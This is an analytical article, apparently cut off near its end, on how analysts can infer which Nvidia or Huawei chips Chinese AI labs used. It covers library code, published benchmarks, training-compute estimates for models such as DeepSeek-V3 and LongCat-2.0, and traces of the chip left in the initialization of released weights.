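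Code may use FP8 only to store data. One of DeepSeek's attention kernels stores its working data in FP8 to save memory, then multiplies in bfloat16. A chip without FP8 circuits could do the same with different code. FP8 arithmetic is evidence for the newer generation, but its absence is hardly any evidence for the A100. Hunyuan-Large's script, for example, uses bfloat16, which runs on both generations.

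The H20, H800, H100 and H200 are all SM90 chips, so the same kernels run on all four. This is a bigger problem for anyone interested in export controls, because the licence rules have treated the four chips very differently.

Measured speeds can sometimes distinguish these chips. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but for 16-bit arithmetic the true figure is about 15% (148 TFLOP/s against 989). A 16-bit benchmark of 580 TFLOP/s therefore can't have come from an H20. The H800 and H100 calculate equally fast, so an analyst would need a benchmark of the links between chips to tell the two models apart.

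### Are the published scripts the real ones?

This assumes that Tencent used the published scripts for its main training run, which Gupta and colleagues don't show. Labs often publish a simple script so that outsiders can train a model further, but do their own pre-training with internal software. The authors write that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large with DeepSpeed, a free Microsoft library that splits a model across many chips. But a lab might also choose DeepSpeed for a script aimed at outsiders, because many of them already know it.

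An analyst can check by comparing the script with the technical report. If the batch size, text length, learning rate and method of splitting the model all match, the script is probably close to the original. If the script is set up for only a few servers and leaves the training data blank, it is probably a starting point for users.

The chips may also belong to someone else. Gupta and colleagues count the H100 among the chips Tencent has publicly said it uses, partly because a paper about GameGen-X, a video game generator, mentions eight H100s. Tencent had announced a similar project, GameGen-O, two months earlier. Gupta and colleagues think the two are the same project under different names, but the GameGen-X paper doesn't mention Tencent. Eight H100s fit in one server, which another institution could easily have owned.

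GameGen-O's website has since disappeared, and its contents survive only in web archives. To avoid losing the code in the same way, Gupta and colleagues copied Tencent's repositories. Anyone doing this work should do the same on the first day.

### Support, measurement and live traffic

Published software can come with three kinds of evidence about a chip:

- *Support* means that the code can run on the chip. A programmer can write such code without owning the chip, and sometimes the chipmaker writes it.
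- *Measurement* means that somebody ran the code on the chip and recorded the speed. This takes at least one chip, which could be rented.
- *Live traffic* means that the lab says chips of this kind are answering real users' requests. Outsiders can't confirm this from the code, so it depends on the lab's honesty.

During its OpenSourceWeek in February 2025, DeepSeek announced FlashMLA, its library for attention (the step in which a model draws on earlier text). DeepSeek described a kernel for Hopper chips, reported a speed of 580 TFLOP/s on the H800, and said the kernel was "now in production". But it didn't say that the production chips were H800s. They could have been H20s, which run the same code and are well suited to inference.

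None of the three shows that a lab trained a model on a chip, unless the code or the statement is specifically about training.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's Blackwell code

DeepSeek's libraries have contained Blackwell code since the summer of 2025, when US rules all but barred sales of Blackwell chips to China. For FlashMLA, at least, the code doesn't show that DeepSeek had the chips by then, given the record of who wrote it.

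A mirror of DeepSeek's *FlashMLA* has a news entry dated 1 August 2025 that credits Nvidia with contributing forward and backward attention kernels for SM100, the Blackwell architecture. Backward kernels are used only in training, to work out how to correct the weights. This one shows only that Nvidia's engineers had Blackwell chips, not that DeepSeek trained on them. The project's notes give the kernels' speeds on a B200 as 1,460 TFLOP/s forward and 1,000 backward, "as reported by NVIDIA".

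*DeepGEMM* added support for SM100 on 20 July 2025, and the news entry announcing it doesn't credit anyone. DeepSeek thanked Nvidia for similar work twelve days later, so the lack of a credit is some reason to think that DeepSeek's own staff wrote this code. The commit history, which records each change to the code and who made it, would be better evidence, since programmers' profiles and email addresses often show who employs them.

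Dates in a commit history can be misleading. Git, the software that keeps these histories, accepts whatever date the programmer's computer supplies, and labs often publish months of private work as a single change. The publication date shows that the code existed by then, but it is poor evidence of when the work began.

Benchmark tables can add a good deal. For FlashMLA's later sparse attention kernels, the notes give these speeds without crediting Nvidia:

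| Task | H800 (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak | B200 (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 640 | 65% | 1,450 | 64% |
| Generating the answer | 410 | 41% | 350 | 16% |

The shares use the H100's peak for the H800 and 2,250 TFLOP/s for the B200. The B200 was slower at generating answers than the H800, which has less than half its peak speed, and this version "is not really optimized yet", according to the notes. DeepSeek or a collaborator evidently had a B200 to test on. But a lab serving most of its users on B200s would have had a strong reason to speed up this kernel, so DeepSeek was probably still relying on Hopper, though it could also have kept a faster version private.

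By December 2026 the B200 figure for generating answers was 1,024 TFLOP/s, nearly three times the earlier figure. The two tests may not be identical, but developers had clearly done a lot of work on Blackwell in between.

Like DeepSeek, MiniMax has published such code. The installation steps for its *MSA*, another attention library, include a check by users that they have an SM100 chip, which is evidence that the library supports the chip. This fits with DePue's inference from MiniMax's model files that the company started a model on Blackwell, though MiniMax could also have written the library for customers abroad.

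Who wrote the code matters just as much for Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in 2025, Huawei's team published instructions for running it on Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Cambricon and Hygon, two other Chinese chipmakers, also announced support for the model on their chips. An analyst who found this code without checking who wrote it might conclude that DeepSeek was using three brands of Chinese chip.

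### DeepSeek's Ascend components

DeepSeek's work on Ascend became public on 30 September 2026, when the company released Ascend versions of its main tools. They include FlashMLA, DeepGEMM and DeepEP, which moves data between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. 中华网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件，联手华为优化128卡超节点* (2026) reports that Huawei staff supported the work and that the two companies were jointly developing a 128-chip system based on the Ascend 950.

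In the measurements that came with these tools, FlashMLA reached up to 95% of the Ascend 950's theoretical peak when reading a prompt and 83% when generating an answer. DeepEP reached about 90% to 95% of the maximum link speed when sending data among up to 32 groups of experts. DeepSeek was still working on larger transfers and on gathering the experts' results.

The conditions of DeepEP's tests are more revealing than the speeds. DeepSeek ran the tests on a proof-of-concept hardware kit from Huawei, with manual adjustments that Huawei had not released to the public. So DeepSeek had early access to Huawei's hardware that an ordinary customer would not have, and some of its best results in September came from a test setup.

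DeepSeek also claims that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026). DeepSeek wrote most of the training kernels for its V4 models in TileLang, a programming language for kernels. The claim means that DeepSeek has removed one obstacle to training on Ascend, but not that it has trained anything there. In the same announcement, DeepSeek says it first proved the approach on Nvidia chips.

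TileLang also makes it harder to identify chips from code. The programmer describes how to divide a calculation into blocks, and the compiler translates that into instructions for a particular chip. 雷峰网 lists Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Ascend 950 among the supported targets, and says that a matrix multiplication that takes over 500 lines in Nvidia's own language takes about 30 in TileLang. One of DeepSeek's other libraries now offers the same commands on Nvidia and Huawei chips and selects the right version when the program starts. As more labs write code this way, their code will contain fewer chip-specific instructions. The block sizes may still be a clue, since programmers choose them to fit a chip's memory.

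### DeepInfer and the December figures

On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users. *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026) reports that it ran on Nvidia's SM100 chips and Huawei's Ascend 950. Hopper was not among the chips listed. The software supported only one model, V4.1-Flash.

Of the two kinds of chip in this release, only Nvidia's had published benchmarks and could run two features that keep a model's output identical from run to run. DeepSeek wrote that one cluster was serving 155 trillion tokens a day and that revenue came to $38 per GPU per hour at off-peak prices. If "GPU" here means an Nvidia chip, as it usually does, DeepSeek was very probably serving users on Blackwell, because DeepInfer supports no other Nvidia generation. This is an inference from two statements,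 neither of which shows where the chips were or who owned them.

DeepInfer is also incomplete. DeepSeek held back its code for balancing work across machines and for managing stored prompts, saying both depend too closely on its internal systems. Outsiders can run the software but can't reproduce DeepSeek's service exactly.

On 1 December DeepSeek added its production code for Ascend. In its announcement, reproduced in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek said that Ascend chips were already handling large-scale user traffic for V4.1 Flash, and gave operating figures for one type of machine built on the Ascend 950DT. 中华网, in *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026), and other outlets reported that DeepSeek compared these with figures for an unnamed competitor.

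| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms |
| Output speed for one user | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s |
| New input read per card | 26,000 tokens/s | 78,000 tokens/s |
| Revenue per card per hour | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

Some of these "live" figures are calculations. DeepSeek's users often send the same text again, for instance when a long conversation continues, and the system can reuse its earlier work. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a reuse rate of 97.2% and a speed, including reused text, of 929,600 input tokens per second per card. That speed equals 26,030, the speed for new text, divided by the 2.8% that is not reused, so it adds no information to the other two figures.

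DeepSeek's revenue figure of 118 yuan per card per hour is also calculated. According to 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, the figures cover two hours, one type of machine and one model, and assume the cards are 80% busy. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million tokens of new input and 0.02 yuan for reused input. A card that only read prompts would earn about 159 yuan an hour at full load, or 127 at 80%. The 80% estimate is within 8% of DeepSeek's figure, even though it leaves out the income from generated text and the cards that generate it.

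The competitor in DeepSeek's table is almost certainly a Blackwell chip. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, suggests the B200 or GB200, because DeepInfer requires SM100 and FlashMLA's documentation compares the B200 with the Ascend 950. In FlashMLA's kernel tests, the B200 is 3.2 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at reading prompts (1,350 TFLOP/s against 425) and 2.8 times as fast at generating answers (1,024 against 372). The competitor in DeepSeek's table reads prompts 3 times as fast as the Ascend card. An H800, at the 640 TFLOP/s in FlashMLA's earlier tests, would have been only about 1.5 times as fast.

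赵 reports that by late November FlashMLA had reached 98.5% of the Ascend 950's peak when reading prompts and 86.1% when generating answers. These kernel figures are consistent with each other, since dividing each speed by its percentage gives the same peak of about 432 TFLOP/s.

Revenue also points to Blackwell. At the exchange rate in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), 318 yuan is about $47, reasonably close to the $38 per GPU that DeepSeek reported in October. But DeepSeek's announcement describes only the Ascend figures as live data, so the table isn't an admission that Blackwell chips were serving users in December.

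DeepSeek didn't say how many Ascend cards it was using or what share of its traffic they carried. As a rough upper estimate, if Ascend cards handled all 155 trillion daily tokens from October, with the same reuse rate and at 80% load, reading the prompts would take about 2,400 cards (1.8 billion tokens a second divided by 744,000 per card). Generating the answers and handling busy hours would take more. If Ascend carried a tenth of the traffic, a few hundred cards could be enough. DeepSeek could truthfully describe either as large-scale. By comparison, 雷峰网 cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek has ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, with deliveries starting in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

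The December release is strong evidence that DeepSeek serves some users on Ascend, because the lab made a specific statement, published the code behind it, and gave figures that mostly agree with one another. It is evidence only about inference, though Huang Haifeng, a commentator quoted by Chu, called the live service an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips". 雷峰网 reported in September that DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia for training, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that training on Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets.

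## Estimating how many chips a training run needed

Code and papers often show which chip a lab used but not how many. Analysts can still estimate the number if the lab has published the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. The arithmetic is short, and most of the error comes from inputs that the lab didn't disclose.

### The formula

The estimate has two steps:

1. Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens
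2. Number of chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × productive time)

The six is roughly the number of operations that training performs on each active weight for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the product to a total, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

In the second step, peak speed times utilization is the useful work one chip does per second. Productive time is the time the cluster spends making progress, so it excludes repairs and restarts. Without the length of the run, the formula gives only a total in chip-days. A run of 100,000 chip-days could have used 1,000 chips for 100 days or 5,000 chips for 20 days.

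Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, applies this method to several Chinese models and treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The first step leaves out attention, the routing of tokens to experts, embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and communication between chips. Attention can be the largest omission, because the computation it needs per token grows with the length of the text. Labs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which lowers utilization because the repeated work takes time but isn't counted.

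### Calibrating on DeepSeek-V3

Utilization is the hardest input to guess, so it helps to have a run where everything else is known. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, using 2.664 million chip-hours. Analysts can therefore run the formula backwards:

- Compute: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP
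- Chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds
- Useful speed per chip: 343 TFLOP/s
- Utilization: 343 ÷ 989 = 35%

The last line uses the H800's 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8. Hopper chips have an 8-bit peak of about 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice as high, and utilization against that peak was 17%. Neither utilization figure is exactly right, because DeepSeek mixed the two formats, but either works for estimating chips if the analyst pairs it with the matching peak. Combining 35% with the 8-bit peak would give an estimate of 1,024 chips, half the true number.

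The disclosed chip-hours may leave out some lost time. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the disclosed total of 2,664,000. A measured total would probably not match the rate exactly, so DeepSeek may have calculated the total from the cluster's steady speed. In that case, the 35% utilization covers only the time the cluster was working.

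*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a measured utilization of about 39% of the 16-bit peak. That figure counts attention, so the formula seems to have left out about a tenth of the work, and it could leave out more for models trained mostly on much longer texts. The 35% figure is still better to use with this formula because it already compensates for the missing work.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an outside analysis, uses general scaling rules to estimate that training V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. This is close to the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for all stages of training.

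Once analysts have calibrated a training speed per chip, they can estimate how many chips a run needed when no count was published. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the food-delivery company Meituan's AI lab, describes a model with an average of 27 billion active parameters, trained on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. At DeepSeek's speed per chip, that would take at least 3,600 H800s. On H20s at the same utilization, it would take about 24,000, because an H20 has only 15% of the H800's peak speed. The estimate is therefore only useful if analysts have some idea which chip Meituan used.

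### Meituan's 50,000 chips

On 30 June 2026 Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 33 to 56 billion of them per token, or about 48 billion on average. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, using over 50,000 chips. Because the chip count is published, the formula can be used to check it.

Multiplying 6 by 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 33 times too high.

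Cunningham assumes that the chips were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B and that 40% to 75% of the time was productive. Cunningham also assumes 30% utilization, the figure Huawei reported for training its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. The base case is about 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. At the 910B's listed peak of 376 TFLOP/s, the same assumptions give 28 to 52 days, and the base case corresponds to about 63% productive time.

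Meituan's statements support this total. 杨 (2026) reports in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day in steady operation. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. According to *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical post by the browser company Tabbit, pre-training took more than a month.

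The arithmetic also resolves a conflict over units. An early version of Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives the training time as "millions of accelerator-hours", but the later version quoted in Nugraha's *LongCat 2.0* (2026) has "accelerator-days". A cluster of 910Bs would need 7.4 million chip-hours even at 100% of its peak speed, and about 25 million at 30%, so "days" must be right if the chips were anything like 910Bs.

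Other details are harder to reconcile. Processing a trillion tokens a day on 50,000 chips requires 67 TFLOP/s per chip, or 18% of a 910B's peak. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* repeats a Chinese article's figure of over 30% utilization. At 30%, all 50,000 chips would have processed 1.7 trillion tokens a day and finished in three weeks. Perhaps the true throughput was well above a trillion tokens a day. Meituan may also have used fewer chips for part of the run, since 杨 reports that it could add and remove chips during training. At 30% utilization, about 30,000 chips would process a trillion tokens a day.

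The calculation shows that Meituan's account is feasible, but not that the chips were Chinese. Roughly 10,000 H800s at DeepSeek's speed could have done the same work in 35 days, so evidence about which chips Meituan used has to come from elsewhere.

### Which chip did Meituan use?

Meituan named no vendor. Its English launch post refers to "AI ASICs", meaning chips built for AI work. Nugraha points out that the post never uses the words "domestic" or "Chinese". Both words do appear in the Chinese announcement, which describes a domestic cluster. This is another reason to collect both language versions of a disclosure.

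Some press reports added a brand name. Park (2026), in *Meituan’s LongCat-2.0 Was Trained Entirely on Chinese Chips*, wrote that the company used more than 50,000 Huawei Ascend chips. *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all quickly confirmed that their hardware supports the model, but support for a finished model is not evidence of which brand’s chips were used to train it.

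The chips were still very likely Huawei's. In an account of the training, 杨 mentions how Meituan handled errors in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. A team using another company's chips would have little reason to work on that library.

It is harder to say which Huawei chip Meituan used. Meituan wrote that its accelerators have "significantly less per-device memory than an H800 (80 GB)". Cunningham argues that this rules out the Ascend 910C, with 128 gigabytes, and the 950 series, with at least 112. That leaves the 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or a comparable chip from another Chinese company.

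As with China Telecom's 8,192 chips, the answer depends on whether Meituan counted packages or dies. If it counted dies, which have 64 gigabytes each, the memory limit doesn't rule out the 910C.

The cluster's layout makes this possibility worth taking seriously. Meituan grouped its chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines, and according to Tabbit it linked the superpods using RoCE, a standard for fast data transfer over Ethernet. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a Huawei system of 48 machines, each with eight dual-die chips, that also uses RoCE to link one system to another. The newsletter Import AI (2025) identifies those chips as 910Cs. So the 910C, counted by die, is at least as good a guess as the 910B.

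The estimate is 33 days whether the chips were 910Bs or 910C dies, because one 910C die has the same listed peak speed as a 910B. But 50,000 910Bs are 50,000 packages, while 50,000 910C dies are only 25,000. If Meituan had used 50,000 complete 910Cs, a trillion tokens a day would mean a utilization of only 9%, which is possible but poor.

Supply doesn't settle the question, because Huawei appears to have shipped enough Ascend chips for a cluster the size of Meituan's. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Meituan's 50,000 chips would be about 10% of the 2024 total or 6% of the 2025 total. They would be a quarter of the lower 2024 estimate of 200,000 910Bs.

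Production figures are more useful for catching a slip in Meituan's launch post. Nugraha noticed that the post mentions "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods" in one place. Ten thousand full superpods with eight chips per machine would contain 3.8 million chips, nearly three times as many as Huawei shipped in both years combined. Meituan must have meant tens of thousands of chips.

### How much each assumption matters

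Meituan disclosed far more than most labs do. To see how wrong an estimate could be with less information, suppose it had not published its chip count. The base case of 35 trillion tokens, 30% utilization and 33 days gives 50,000 chips. The table shows the estimate when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

| Input | Base value | Chips if halved | Chips if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
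| Utilization | 30% | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Tokens | 35 trillion | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Duration | 33 days | 100,000 | 25,000 |

Utilization in a run like this could realistically be 15% instead of 30%, but not 60%. The public recipe that the Shenzhen team started from reached under 12% on V4-Pro, and the team's best result was 34%.

If all three inputs are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimate is wrong by a factor of eight, which gives a full range of about 6,000 to 400,000 chips. But errors usually partly cancel. If each input is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of about 3.3, so a fair summary is 15,000 to 170,000 chips.

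That range is wide, but it can still rule out some claims. For example, under any reasonable assumptions, a lab could not have trained such a model in a month on 500 of these chips. The estimate can't distinguish 40,000 chips from 60,000, so a published figure of "47,300 chips" would be falsely precise.

The best way to narrow the range is to find one more disclosed fact. A figure for tokens per day, like the one 杨 reports, replaces the guesses about tokens and duration, though the analyst still has to assume a utilization.

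### Kimi K3 and the missing token count

Moonshot AI has not said how many tokens it trained Kimi K3 on, and that is the most important input for estimating the chips needed. Cunningham's *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) takes the model's 104.2 billion active parameters from Moonshot's technical report and uses LongCat-2.0's 35 trillion training tokens as a working assumption.

The formula then gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham's figure is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the tokens. Moonshot's previous large model is an equally reasonable starting point for estimating the tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), the lab's report, says that model had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot might have used about as much text for K3, or increased it in proportion to the active parameters.

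The last column below shows how many H800s a 90-day run would need at DeepSeek's speed, with no lost time.

| Assumption about tokens | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | H800s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| Same as LongCat-2.0 | 35 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 8,200 |
| Same tokens per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 50 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 11,800 |

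All three assumptions are defensible, but the highest result is more than three times the lowest. Moonshot's use of H800s is also an assumption. With B200s at the same utilization, it would have needed less than half as many chips.

Published ranges can leave out uncertainty about the token count. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The range accounts for uncertainty in utilization and time lost to failures, but it assumes 35 trillion tokens throughout. With Kimi K2's token count, the central estimate would fall to about 22 days. Other estimates, including the chip counts that DePue published with the study of model files, may also rely on this kind of fixed assumption.

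Even so, K3 is well below 10²⁶ FLOP in all three rows of the table. The 2023 US executive order on AI set that figure as a reporting threshold, and many people came to treat it as the mark of a frontier model. Moonshot would have needed to train K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it.

### From one run to a company's whole stock

Even a perfect estimate covers only the chips used in one training run. Labs also need chips to test designs and data, train small trial models, recover from failed runs, do post-training and serve users. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a lab uses to develop a model.

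The dispute over the cost of DeepSeek-V3 arose largely because people confused the run with everything else. DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost of training at $5.576 million:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the text length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

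The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total estimates what the final run would have cost a customer renting the chips. DeepSeek's actual spending could have been very different. If an H800 cost $30,000, for example, buying 2,048 of them would have cost about $61 million before servers, buildings or electricity. The total also excludes salaries and, according to DeepSeek, earlier research and experiments. The 5,000 hours of post-training are far too few to have included training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used in that stage to teach V3 to reason.

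DeepSeek explained fairly clearly what the $5.6 million figure covered, but many commentators in early 2025 compared it with American companies' total spending on AI, which made DeepSeek look hundreds of times cheaper.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that others doubted the chip-hours themselves. It compares DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. The models' designs explain the elevenfold gap, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times DeepSeek's 37 billion. Meta trained Llama on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 341 TFLOP/s per chip, almost the same as DeepSeek's 343.

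This makes DeepSeek's reported hours quite believable. The speed they imply isn't especially impressive for the arithmetic format DeepSeek used, because Meta reached it with slower 16-bit arithmetic. Anyone who doubts the hours would need to explain why they imply such an ordinary speed, though the agreement doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported them honestly.

Estimates of DeepSeek's whole stock of chips were much higher than 2,048. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis soon published an estimate of about 50,000 Hopper chips, which it said were a mix of H800s, H100s and H20s. The two claims have very different implications for export controls, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s and H20s to China for a time, but not H100s.

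Neither claim contradicts the V3 report, because a lab with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. The run's 2.788 million hours would be about 0.6% of the hours available on such a fleet in a year, so the run establishes little more than a minimum for the fleet's size.

Adding the rest of the development work doesn't raise that minimum much. If V3's final run used a fifth of the chip-hours in the whole programme, DeepSeek needed about 14 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million at the same rental price. A cluster of 2,048 chips could supply them in about nine and a half months. DeepSeek could therefore have developed V3 without a large hidden fleet, although it may have had one.

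Inference can take as many chips as training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that each H800 in DeepSeek's service generated an average of 1,850 tokens a second. At that rate, a service generating 200 billion tokens a day would need about 1,250 H800s to generate answers, and more to process prompts and handle busy hours. An estimate based on training compute would leave out these chips.

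Analysts can just as easily make the opposite mistake of treating the whole stock as training capacity. Fifty thousand chips as fast as the H800 could do 24 times as much work as V3's cluster in the same 54 days. An analyst who assumed that DeepSeek would use them all to train its next model would expect a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That estimate would be too high if most of the chips were serving users or were H20s, which are poorly suited to training. By July 2026 DeepSeek also had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked investor transcript that Cunningham examined, and those could plausibly have handled much of its inference and post-training.

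## Finding traces of the chip in released weights

A chip count depends on knowing which chip the lab used, and many labs don't say. When a lab releases its model, the chip can sometimes be identified from the weights. In the study published on 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, linked six recent models from four Chinese companies to Blackwell by working out how the models' starting values were laid out. He found that earlier models from the same companies match Hopper.

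### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training begins, developers give every weight a random-looking starting value, a step called initialization. A program calculates these values from a single number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same values, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A large model has so many weights that a chip splits the job of filling them in among thousands of threads, which run in parallel. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) describes how this works in PyTorch. The seed gives each thread its own fixed stream of numbers. The first thread fills the first place in a block of weights, the second thread fills the second place, and so on. Once every thread has filled one place, the first thread fills the next empty place with the next number in its stream.

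The thread count therefore determines each number's position. In the table below, A1, A2 and A3 are the first three numbers in thread A's stream, and the other threads' numbers are labelled the same way.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
| 4 threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 |

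Both rows use the same seed, but their numbers differ at every position after position 3. Someone who knew the streams could work out the number of threads from positions 4 to 6 alone.

When PyTorch fills a large array of weights on an Nvidia chip, it uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing blocks, or streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The number of threads therefore depends on how many SMs the chip has.

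| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM (the server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Chips in the same row leave the same trace, so a match with 132 SMs can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, although the export rules treated them differently. The H20 is easier to identify because it has only 78 SMs and so would use 159,744 threads. An analyst can therefore use weights to tell an H20 from an H800, which isn't possible with code written for Hopper.

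A block must also have more than 270,336 weights to distinguish Hopper from Blackwell, because the first 270,336 numbers land in the same places on both, just as the first three do in the small example. The biggest tables in these models are large enough, with hundreds of millions of weights.

### Why the trace survives training

Training leaves some weights almost untouched, so traces of the chip can survive in them. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token it can read, and training corrects a row only when its token appears in the text. Developers usually include some spare tokens that never appear, and the rows for these keep their starting values.

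Very few weights remain intact in this way. *В 6 китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an account of the study on the Russian site iXBT, reports that 57,344 of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights did. V3 uses 7,168 numbers for each token, and 57,344 is exactly eight times that, so these weights are probably the rows of eight spare tokens.

Training changes most other weights a great deal, but they keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values (DePue, quoted by Owen). A trained weight is its starting value plus all the corrections made during training. If the corrections are large, the starting value has little effect on the result, but weights that started higher still tend to end up slightly higher.

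This tendency is easy to detect across millions of weights, even though it is invisible in any one of them. Two unrelated lists of 25 million numbers typically have a correlation (a measure of how closely they move together, with 1 for a perfect match) of about 0.0002 by chance. A real correlation of 0.01 is tiny, but it is 50 times the chance level.

Independent research supports the idea that training doesn't fully erase the starting values. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *SeedPrints*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, that a model's seed affects its predictions even after training. They first gave an untrained model 10,000 sequences of random tokens. The model predicted some tokens far more often than others. Roughly 20% of the tokens accounted for its predictions on 80% of the sequences, and the seed determined which tokens these were.

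Training mostly overwrote these preferences. The correlation between the trained and untrained models fell to about 0.006 and settled there, still above chance. Tong and colleagues then built a statistical test for whether two models started from the same untrained model. It checks whether the two models rank the random inputs similarly on each of the outputs that both favor least.

They tested models trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their seed. When they compared each trained model with its own untrained version, the p-values (the chance that unrelated models would look this closely linked) ranged from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.007. Pairs with different seeds gave p-values from 0.21 to 0.68, which is no evidence of a link. The test also worked almost perfectly on 58 released models that developers had fine-tuned, compressed, merged or otherwise altered.

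The seed can even affect the text a model writes. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on identical data and could still tell from the text which model had written it when only the seed differed.

These papers support only part of DePue's method. Tong and colleagues didn't try to identify a chip, and they had the untrained models to compare with, which DePue had to reconstruct. They seem to report that a given seed favored the same tokens on different types of GPU, which appears to conflict with a layout that changes from chip to chip. The most likely explanation is that their software assigned the starting values in a way that didn't depend on the GPU. If so, some models trained on Nvidia chips will have no readable trace.

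### Searching for the seed and the chip

Labs don't normally publish their seeds, so DePue had to search for the seed and the thread count together. The procedure, as Owen describes it, has four steps:

1. Pick a candidate seed and thread count, and calculate the starting values they would produce.
2. Compare these values with some of the released weights.
3. Repeat this for all the other candidates and keep the best match.
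4. Test the winner on weights that played no part in the search, without adjusting anything.

The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, so many that some wrong ones will match fairly well by luck. DePue measured matches in sigma, the typical size of a chance result, and expected the best false match to reach about 8 sigma.

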